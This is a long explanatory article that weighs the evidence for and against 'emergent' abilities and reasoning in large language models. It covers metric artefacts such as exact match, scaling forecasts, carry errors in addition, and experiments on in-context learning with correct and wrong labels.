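# Has emergent reasoning in large language models been debunked? The contested evidence

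## What do people mean by "reasoning" and "emergent" in a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether such models acquire abilities that nobody trained into them, especially reasoning. Researchers who think they do often call these abilities "emergent". Sceptics attribute the same results to how researchers measured them, to memorised patterns or to loose wording. According to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the US House Science Committee wrote that the best-known paper on emergence had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

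"Emergent" and "reasoning" each have several meanings in this dispute, and evidence that sinks a claim in one meaning can leave the others untouched.

### How developers make a language model

Training starts with a network whose weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, are random. A training program runs text through the network, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples produces a base model. The average error of its predictions, called the pretraining loss, falls smoothly as developers scale up by adding data, computing power and weights.

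Developers then train the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training program rewards those that people prefer or, in mathematics and coding, those that a check shows to be correct.

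Users then steer the finished model with a prompt, the text it responds to. A prompt may include worked examples, and in-context learning means doing a new task from such examples with no change to the model's weights. In 2022, researchers found that models solved simple logic and mathematics problems better when the prompt showed written-out working or just asked for it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The working that a model writes between the question and its answer is called the chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The first was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

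### Four meanings of "emergent"

**Appearing suddenly with scale.** *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergent abilities as those absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Taken literally, the first half of that definition is weak, because an ability that improved gradually over a hundred model sizes would satisfy it. CSET points out that the term, as used in the paper, clearly also implies suddenness and unpredictability, and most of the later argument has been about those two properties.

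An ability is sometimes called emergent if the model was **not explicitly trained for** it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found this usage ambiguous. It may mean that the training data contained nothing the model could have learned the ability from. Or it may mean only that the developers did not know such data was there, in which case, they say, training an LLM only reveals, at great expense, what is on the Web. For example, it is no surprise that a model produces plausible chess moves when the Web is full of chess transcripts. The first reading is the interesting one, and they argue that nobody has established it for any ability. Doing so would require showing that the training text contains no relevant evidence. That is impossible when companies keep the text secret, and no good method exists even when they publish it. Sceptics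 face the same problem when they try to trace a particular answer back to its source.

Some writers use "emergent" in nearly the opposite way. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that it can cover everything a model picks up implicitly during next-token training, which makes it mean little more than "learned". Developers explicitly train reasoning models on mathematics and code, so for those subjects the claim to an untrained ability has to rest on base models, or on skills that the training did not reward.

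Some people use "emergent" to mean **internal structure that nobody programmed**. Programmers write the training procedure, and training produces the strategies stored in the weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the company's own models as learning strategies that its developers cannot simply read off. This general claim is true of every trained network, even a tiny one that sorts film reviews into good and bad, and no experiment could refute it. It becomes testable once somebody names a structure and asserts that the network uses it. Researchers did this for a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, which they said held a representation of the board.

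Scientists who study complex systems used the word "emergence" long before language models existed. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say the core of emergence is a shorter description of a system, in new and coarser variables, that still predicts what the system will do. For example, one could in principle predict how water flows by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts it from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and can ignore the molecules. For Krakauer and colleagues, a sudden jump in ability is neither necessary for emergence nor enough to show it. They see no emergence in a program that starts working when its last missing piece is added, although it also improves suddenly.

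Large-scale order in water arises from molecules that are alike and follow simple rules. In a language model, training adjusts each weight individually on a vast body of human writing, so order in the output may just reproduce order in the writing. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that good answers alone cannot establish emergence in a trained system. They say researchers must also look inside the model, identify the coarse variables and show that these account for its behaviour, and they judge the evidence so far provocative but incomplete. A system can be competent without meeting this standard, as a pocket calculator is when it performs functions its designers deliberately built in.

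Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, starts from the same science but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Havlík considers all the abilities of deep networks emergent because nobody can deduce them from the activity of single neurons, and treats the competing definitions of emergence as descriptions of different features of one phenomenon. Krakauer and colleagues instead require a compact theory that works, so an experiment could overturn a claim of emergence under their definition but not under Havlík's.

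### Why a measurement artefact leaves the ability in place

The "rigorous statistical analysis" that the House committee had in mind was *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which traced the sudden jumps to the choice of score. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its accuracy per digit rises to 99 per cent, it gets about 90 per cent of whole answers right. An improvement that looks modest when scored by the digit therefore looks like a leap when only whole answers count.

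If the leap comes from the choice of score, it is not evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. But whichever score is used, the better model can add ten-digit numbers and the worse one mostly cannot. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did not deny this, and the news site The Decoder reported their warning that the work does not rule out emergent abilities in large models. Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, argued in a later post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is not much help. "Debunked" can therefore apply, at most, to the claims that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably. Neither score shows how the model arrives at its sums.

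### Three meanings of "reasoning"

In the loosest sense, a model reasons if it gets right answers to problems that need several steps, however it reaches them. Most tests use this definition. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning in LLMs as something researchers observe mainly through behaviour.

A stricter meaning of "reasoning" concerns how the model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Under this definition, each step has to follow from the earlier ones and the conclusion has to depend on them, so correct steps that had no influence on the answer would not count. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) complains that researchers now use the word to describe the format of the output and no longer the process that produces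 it.

An even stricter definition of reasoning requires a procedure that works on any instance of a problem, whatever its length or wording. Højer offers a way to measure something close to this. If a change *t* to a text *x* leaves its logic alone, such as new names for the people in a word problem, the model's probabilities for the next token after *x* and after *t*(*x*) should differ by no more than some small amount ε. If a rule of logic takes *x* to a conclusion *y*, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ small. For a perfect reasoner, ε and δ would both be zero.

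Højer concludes that language models do not reason, because a language model is formally a Markov process, whose next output depends only on the text currently in its context, and next-token training does not enforce the logical regularities. But a computer doing long addition in a finite memory is also a Markov process, and training that does not guarantee a regularity may still produce one. Højer's measures are more useful than this argument, and experiments can determine how large ε and δ are for a given model.

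### One sum, three verdicts

Adding two long numbers shows how these meanings differ. The school method runs from right to left: add a column, write down the last digit, carry the one. A language model that has to write only the answer starts at the left, with no written carries to go on. In 2,358 + 4,645, the first digit of the answer depends on the last column. There 8 + 5 makes 13, the carry brings the tens to 10, the next carry brings the hundreds to 10, and the total is 7,003. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models they studied use a shortcut that predicts each carry from just the next column to the right. This is enough for most sums of two numbers, but not for this one, because the hundreds digits add up to 9 and whether they produce a carry depends on columns further to the right.

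Such a model answers most short sums correctly but lacks the general procedure. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found much the same in leading models of 2025. They gave the models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually wrote and ran a short program. The general procedure behind that system's correct answers was in the program.

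People who know long addition also make slips, so errors alone do not show that a model lacks the method. Bie and colleagues found that many of the wrong carries were distributed roughly as independent accidents would be. If the chance of error at each risky column is *p*, a sum with *n* such columns comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 86 per cent for a 1 per cent risk and 15 columns. But the location of the errors points to a shortcut, because they clustered at columns summing to 9 or 10, where a rough estimate of the carry would go wrong, and were much less common at other carries.

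*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which an AI agent wrote an addition circuit directly into the weights of two small models. In all ten attempts, the altered model added numbers of up to 30 digits without an error on the test and without writing out any working. One of the same models, fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 25,600 practice sums of up to 12 digits, got 91.5 per cent right within that range and none at 21 to 30 digits. The circuit is not emergent, since the agent designed it. It looks like a general procedure, but a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that each sum to 9 can break it. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so five given columns all do so about once in 100,000 cases. A test of random sums will therefore rarely expose the flaw, and the model can get a perfect score despite it.

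Neither result settles whether written steps support an answer. Dalton (2026) studied that question in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using Olmo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of further training. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one quantity from a network's internal activations, could recover the carries in a sum. But when Dalton swapped in activations from a sum with the opposite carry, the model failed in all 64 trials to give the complete answer that the swap should have produced. The network may still use the carry in a form that the swap missed. The written steps mattered more, and chains of thought from the final version led to more right answers whichever version finished the sum. The version one stage earlier was about as sensitive to its written carries as the final one,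 but without a comparable gain in accuracy, so steps can influence an answer without making it right.

### What would count against each claim

| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence that leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|
| The ability appears suddenly with scale | Results from smaller models predict the larger model's score in advance | A smooth fall in pretraining loss, since single tasks may still jump |
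| Nobody trained the model for it | Training text or rewards that already cover the task | Occasional errors on the task |
| The network built and uses a particular internal structure | Well-aimed interventions on the structure fail to change the output as predicted | The ordinary origin of the structure in next-token training |
| A compact higher-level description explains the behaviour | Only a description nearly as large as the network predicts what it does | The absence of any jump |
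| The model gets right answers to multi-step problems | Low scores on new problems of the same kind | Odd, wrong or missing working |
| The steps support the conclusion | Steps that do not follow, or an answer that stays the same when somebody alters the steps it should depend on | A right answer that the model can also give without written steps |
| The model has a procedure for any instance | Errors that cluster where a shortcut would fail, or answers that shift with irrelevant details | Scattered slips |

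## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or only on some measures?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which set off the dispute, mostly collects results that other researchers had already published. Its graphs plot test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, with one point for each model. On the tasks the paper lists as emergent, scores stay at the level of random guessing across a wide range of compute and then climb well above it.

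### The curves of 2022

In many of the tasks, a model sees a few worked examples and then answers a new question. On a set of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the weights of the network). Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reports 1 per cent accuracy on three-digit addition alone at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

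Other entries on the list are techniques that help only once a model is large enough. Asking for a chain of thought beat asking for just the answer only from about 10²³ training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. But fine-tuning a model to write out intermediate results helped with eight-digit addition from just 40 million parameters, so the abilities did not all appear at the same model size.

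Experts extrapolated wrongly from early results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and they suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

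Wei and colleagues had also considered whether the jumps came from how answers were scored. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their accuracy was still at chance. But they thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

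### How steady progress can look like a leap

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the point about scoring into a mathematical model. In it, the loss on each token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. For illustration they used a power law, ℓ = (N/c)^α, with c a positive constant and α negative. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability that the language model gives to the right token, so p = e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

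Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that a model scores a point only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a ten-digit answer, with one token per digit, the numbers are:

| Chance that each digit is right (p) | Loss per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
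|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 corrects three more digits in ten and adds about 11 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.98 adds 71 points, although it corrects fewer than two more digits in ten.

Small tests can make improvement look more sudden than it is. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Large gaps between model sizes can have the same effect. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a graph shows any change over the last, 26-fold increase in size as a single step.

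Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors in real answers are not independent, so they tested their mathematical model's predictions on GPT-3. They gave it two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, each after two worked examples. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model performed above chance and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

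For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues relied largely on published results. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores, at most five showed signs of a jump. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced it with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared on some LaMDA tasks.

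They also produced "emergence" on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported it. In one family of small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

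The image experiments prove that a harsh score can create a jump by itself, but not that every published jump arose this way. The BIG-Bench figures are weaker evidence than they look. If most tests use exact match or multiple-choice grade, most jumps will occur under those scores whatever causes them. The other 8 per cent of jumps were not shown to survive a change of score, because the figure only counts the score under which each jump appeared. The automatic index behind the "at most five" compares the full range of scores with the typical step between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues report that the index had to exceed 100 to count as emergence, but four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get only 8.5.

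The paper does not rule out emergent abilities, but Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### A smooth curve is not a forecast

Berti and colleagues, like Wei, object to partial credit for sums, since edit distance puts 2,724 only one token away from 9,724. They also object that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10 to 100 per cent looks the same size as a rise from 1 to 10 per cent.

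Their third objection is less convincing. They cite jumps that persist when answers get partial credit, including one in French-to-English translation measured by BLEU, which counts short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference version. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that BLEU drops steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly, so a score that gives partial credit can still be nonlinear.

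Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a more serious problem. Many tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, have no obvious smoother score, and researchers may identify one only after they have seen the jump. Predicting exact-match accuracy from p, the per-token accuracy, also requires a forecast of p, and small errors in that forecast compound as answers get longer. If p is forecast at 0.95 but turns out to be 0.98, the predicted score on ten-token answers is 60 per cent instead of 82. On 100-token answers, it is 0.6 per cent instead of 13.

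Multiple-choice tests pose a further difficulty, because comparing the right answer with the other options can weaken the link between score and scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute across models, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of questions. When the score also took the other options into account, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high, and the share was lower still for accuracy.

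Predictability is lost because the model's choice also depends on how it spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and there are three other options. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model picks correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it picks that one. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question, because fluctuations in these probabilities do not average out over a test. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability, although the same score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results in the 2023 paper.

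### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, plus 28 smaller runs, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested the models on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

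On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), C-Eval (a Chinese exam set), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. If loss matters more than size, the size at which an ability appears should vary between models. Du and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, after training on more and better-filtered text.

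To address the objection about scoring, they also measured MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, which a model can get by giving each of four options a 25 per cent probability on every question. Models above the threshold were becoming less confidently wrong without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly over a stretch in which the model gets no better at the task.

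Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a jump, though, since scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. They did not check the mathematics problems with continuous scores. The 2.2 figure also depends on their text and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so other developers cannot apply it directly.

Equal loss does not guarantee equal ability when the training data differ. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues trained an English-centred model further on other languages, including Basque. One version saw only the new language, and another saw a mix with 20 per cent English. The two ended with nearly identical loss on the new language but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the mixed version gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never improved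 sharply. Elhady and colleagues traced the gap to the version without English losing its ability to learn in context.

Gu and colleagues, also covered in the same survey, suggest why real thresholds might exist. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, or above a certain model size, it began to learn them, and the loss itself changed sharply. They explain this by limited capacity. Training devotes the network's weights to whatever reduces the loss most, so a small topic gets almost none until learning it would reduce the loss more than other uses of those weights.

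An average can also stay flat while the scores that make it up change. Berti and colleagues report that Wu and Lo sorted MMLU questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, and the overall score climbed sharply once both were rising. By fitting the groups separately, Wu and Lo predicted this climb better than the usual S-shaped curve did.

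### Training the same model many times

Most scaling graphs show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size with different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

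At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly solved the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their accuracy rose mostly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A graph with one run per size can therefore show a leap or a steady climb by chance. On a counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found examples of both among runs with identical data and settings.

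When they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, the runs still split into two groups. That score still resembles exact match, since one badly predicted digit is enough to ruin it, so their experiment with an existing language model is a better check. They took Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, randomised its final attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions. Over 80 repetitions, one group scored near zero because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the ordinary loss on the answers. It is real, but the runs differed mostly in whether they learned the answer format, which is very different from reasoning.

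Zhao and colleagues found a hard limit in the addition task. Models with a single layer always failed on longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A published curve may therefore rise sharply only at a size well above the smallest at which the ability is possible.

By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed two sets of finished models, one of 1,186 and another of 4,569 from a public leaderboard, on twelve benchmarks in all, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But these models differ in architecture, data and later training, so the average over thousands of them would look smooth even if each family improved abruptly at its own size.

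Abrupt changes also occur within single training runs, as in grokking. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. These measures describe the model's text and do not test whether it can solve problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a real change of mechanism.

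### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Small models are already useful for choosing training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a comparison of 25 bodies of training text at 14 model scales. When scores were based on the probability a model gave to the right answer, results on MMLU and several other benchmarks were more than 80 per cent predictable from 0.01 per cent of the target compute. DataDecide aims to pick the better training text, which is easier than predicting when a model will start to solve a task.

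*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) addresses the claim that nobody can extrapolate from models that score near zero. It helped small models by showing them the opening of a worked solution, showing them the whole solution with some words masked, or blending their next-token predictions with those of a stronger model. Without help, the models in the main series scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7 per cent.

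Scores rose smoothly with both help and compute, so one equation could cover the two:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, F is a floor, and the β values are constants fitted to the data. One unit of help has the same effect as β₂/β₁ units of C. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for an unaided model. Because of the floor, the equation can describe a flat line that suddenly turns upwards and still predict where the turn will occur.

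Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9 per cent. A conventional extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families, on GSM8K and two much harder tests, their method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for conventional extrapolation.

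The large models already existed, so the test used withheld results. The method needs worked solutions, and the GSM8K forecast also used a stronger model that had access to them. The main comparisons exclude model families in which every member scored zero, so they do not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, addressed that problem of false alarms in predicting when an ability appears during training. The ability was induction, which means continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds and watched for a known precursor, a component that attends to the previous token. The precursor formed about 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of the training run, and its timing predicted almost perfectly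 the order in which the runs acquired the ability (a correlation of 0.977). A warning based on the training loss predicted the order equally well but came only about 50 steps before the ability.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The predicted interval contained the moment when induction appeared in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. But in a language where the precursor was useful even without induction, the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs that Howe had prevented from learning induction. A rule that also required early signs of copying gave none. Such forecasts require knowing how an ability works, and nobody knows this for most abilities of large models.

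### Sudden, unpredictable, real

Abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, but less often than the 2022 list suggests. On long sums, most of the jump comes from steady improvement in the accuracy of each digit. Continuous scores still show thresholds, or splits between training runs, on exam questions, on recall of stored facts, and in small models that learn a rule. It is unknown whether the largest models acquire multi-step reasoning this way, partly because repeating their training hundreds of times would be far too expensive.

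Calling emergent abilities "unpredictable" was fair given the forecasting methods of 2022, but it is wrong as a general claim. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted a score on school mathematics from models that could barely do any. No comparable method exists yet for abilities that nobody has thought to test, or for tasks without a worked solution.

Larger models solve problems that smaller ones fail, and Schaeffer and colleagues never denied this. GPT-3's jump disappears when its answers are scored by edit distance, but the larger models still do better on that measure.

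## What has been claimed about learning from examples in the prompt, and what failed to hold up?

Schaeffer and colleagues explained why some scores jump, but not where the abilities of larger models come from. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments and concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from a mix of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. This broad claim depends on what in-context learning is, which researchers also disagree about.

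### Are emergent abilities only in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues argue that a good score on a prompt with worked examples does not measure what a model can do unaided, because the examples show it what to do. When they removed the examples, they found no emergent reasoning. Base models failed the benchmark tasks, and only models with instruction tuning (fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions) could still solve a range of them.

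Lu and colleagues proposed "implicit" in-context learning to explain that exception. They suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into the form that examples would have given it. A model asked for 920,214 × 2,939 would then behave as if the prompt had first listed other multiplications with their answers. They do not claim that the model literally does this, and they leave the mechanism to later research.

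They tested the theory by comparing Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model given no examples, with GPT models that had no instruction tuning but were given examples. A model counted as solving a task if it beat random guessing, and a lenient score accepted correct answers that were worded differently. They argued that such different models would be unlikely to solve the same tasks if reasoning had emerged, but the tasks the models solved overlapped substantially.

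That is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because two competent models will both tend to solve the easier tasks, however each of them works. The term "in-context learning" describes what models do without explaining how they do it. A model that infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a fourth case may be reasoning in an ordinary sense of the word.

Some of Lu and colleagues' supporting arguments rely on a standard that people would fail. They say that a model with emergent reasoning would not state falsehoods fluently, need carefully worded prompts, or reach right answers through wrong steps, but people who can reason do all three.

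The newest model they tested was text-davinci-003, a close relative of the first ChatGPT. They expected the same result from GPT-4 but could not test it because its base version was not available. They tested no reasoning models, so their experiments cannot show what reinforcement learning on long chains of thought adds. Their claim that LLMs can be deployed "without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities" is far stronger than benchmark results on older models can support.

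In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, three of the same researchers (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) then studied what instruction tuning contributes. They tuned 90 models, built from Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The tuned models' scores correlated significantly with the scores their base versions got when given examples in the prompt. The researchers inferred that pretraining data limits what a tuned model can do, just as it limits a base model. But a tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so some correlation is to be expected. The correlation would also be the same if tuning raised every score by 30 points, so it cannot show that pretraining data sets a limit.

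Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, generalised the theory into a position they call context-directed extrapolation: an LLM extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. For example, given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. The most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" is surely 11, so the model is not just repeating likely text. But the person who wrote the examples had already found the rule, *a* + *b* + 1, and the examples demonstrate it. In their terms, models can "understand" a generalisation that somebody demonstrates, but cannot "apply" knowledge to new material unless somebody has supplied the generalisation.

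They extend this to the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, arguing that long chains of thought guide the extrapolation better but don't change its nature. Their evidence is that these models still make things up and fail on altered versions of familiar problems. These failures show that the models have limits but don't establish that extrapolation is the mechanism, since a different mechanism could have limits too.

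The position is also hard to test unless somebody separately measures what the training data contained. Otherwise, one can explain any success by saying the model extrapolated from something relevant in the data, and any failure by saying the data contained nothing relevant. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues suggest getting around this by changing a familiar task so that memory no longer helps.

Lu and colleagues' claim holds only in a narrower form. In models up to early 2023, many of the abilities on the 2022 list needed either examples in the prompt or instruction tuning in addition to next-token training. The experiments do not rule out that these abilities involve reasoning.

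### Do the labels in the examples matter?

Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and a new review for the model to mark. If the model learns the task from the examples, wrong labels should make its answers much worse. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 5 percentage points or less in nearly all cases. They tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two scoring methods, on up to 26 datasets.

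Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the more common scoring method. Prompts that listed only texts or only labels worked about as poorly as prompts with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model the kind of text it will get, the available labels and the answer format, and that the model then does the task with what it learned in pretraining. They wrote that if "learning" means capturing the link between inputs and labels, their results suggest that LLMs do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

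Assigning labels at random in a two-option task still leaves about half of them right, so it is a mild test of whether correct labels matter. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels on 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. In their own set-up, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels they made wrong. That comes to a drop of about 15 points for random labels on a two-option task, and about 31 points when every label is wrong.

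The effect of wrong labels also varied widely around the average. On a hate-speech dataset, the model GPT-J scored as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Labels mattered least on tasks where the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels, since there was little accuracy to lose. One of the two scoring methods Min and colleagues used, which measures how probable the text is given the label instead of the reverse, also makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels. Min and colleagues had themselves reported a gap of nearly 14 points in their most extreme case.

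In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a team mostly from Google reversed every label in the examples, so that "positive" marked the bad reviews, and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent. If it had reversed all its original answers, it would have scored about 10 per cent. Smaller models mostly kept giving the true labels. Large models also did well when the labels were "foo" and "bar", whose meanings could be learned only from the examples. Instruction tuning made models better at using "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels.

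Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, built a task that no model could have seen, using private messages that two of them had exchanged. Models had to work out from examples which of the two had written a new message. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and accuracy rose with more examples. The models had surely encountered the general idea of identifying an author, but not these two people's private writing styles.

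Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test with more examples and measured the probability each model gave to the right label. When a model could do the task, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse. The effect grew with the number of examples, and Min and colleagues had mostly used only 16.

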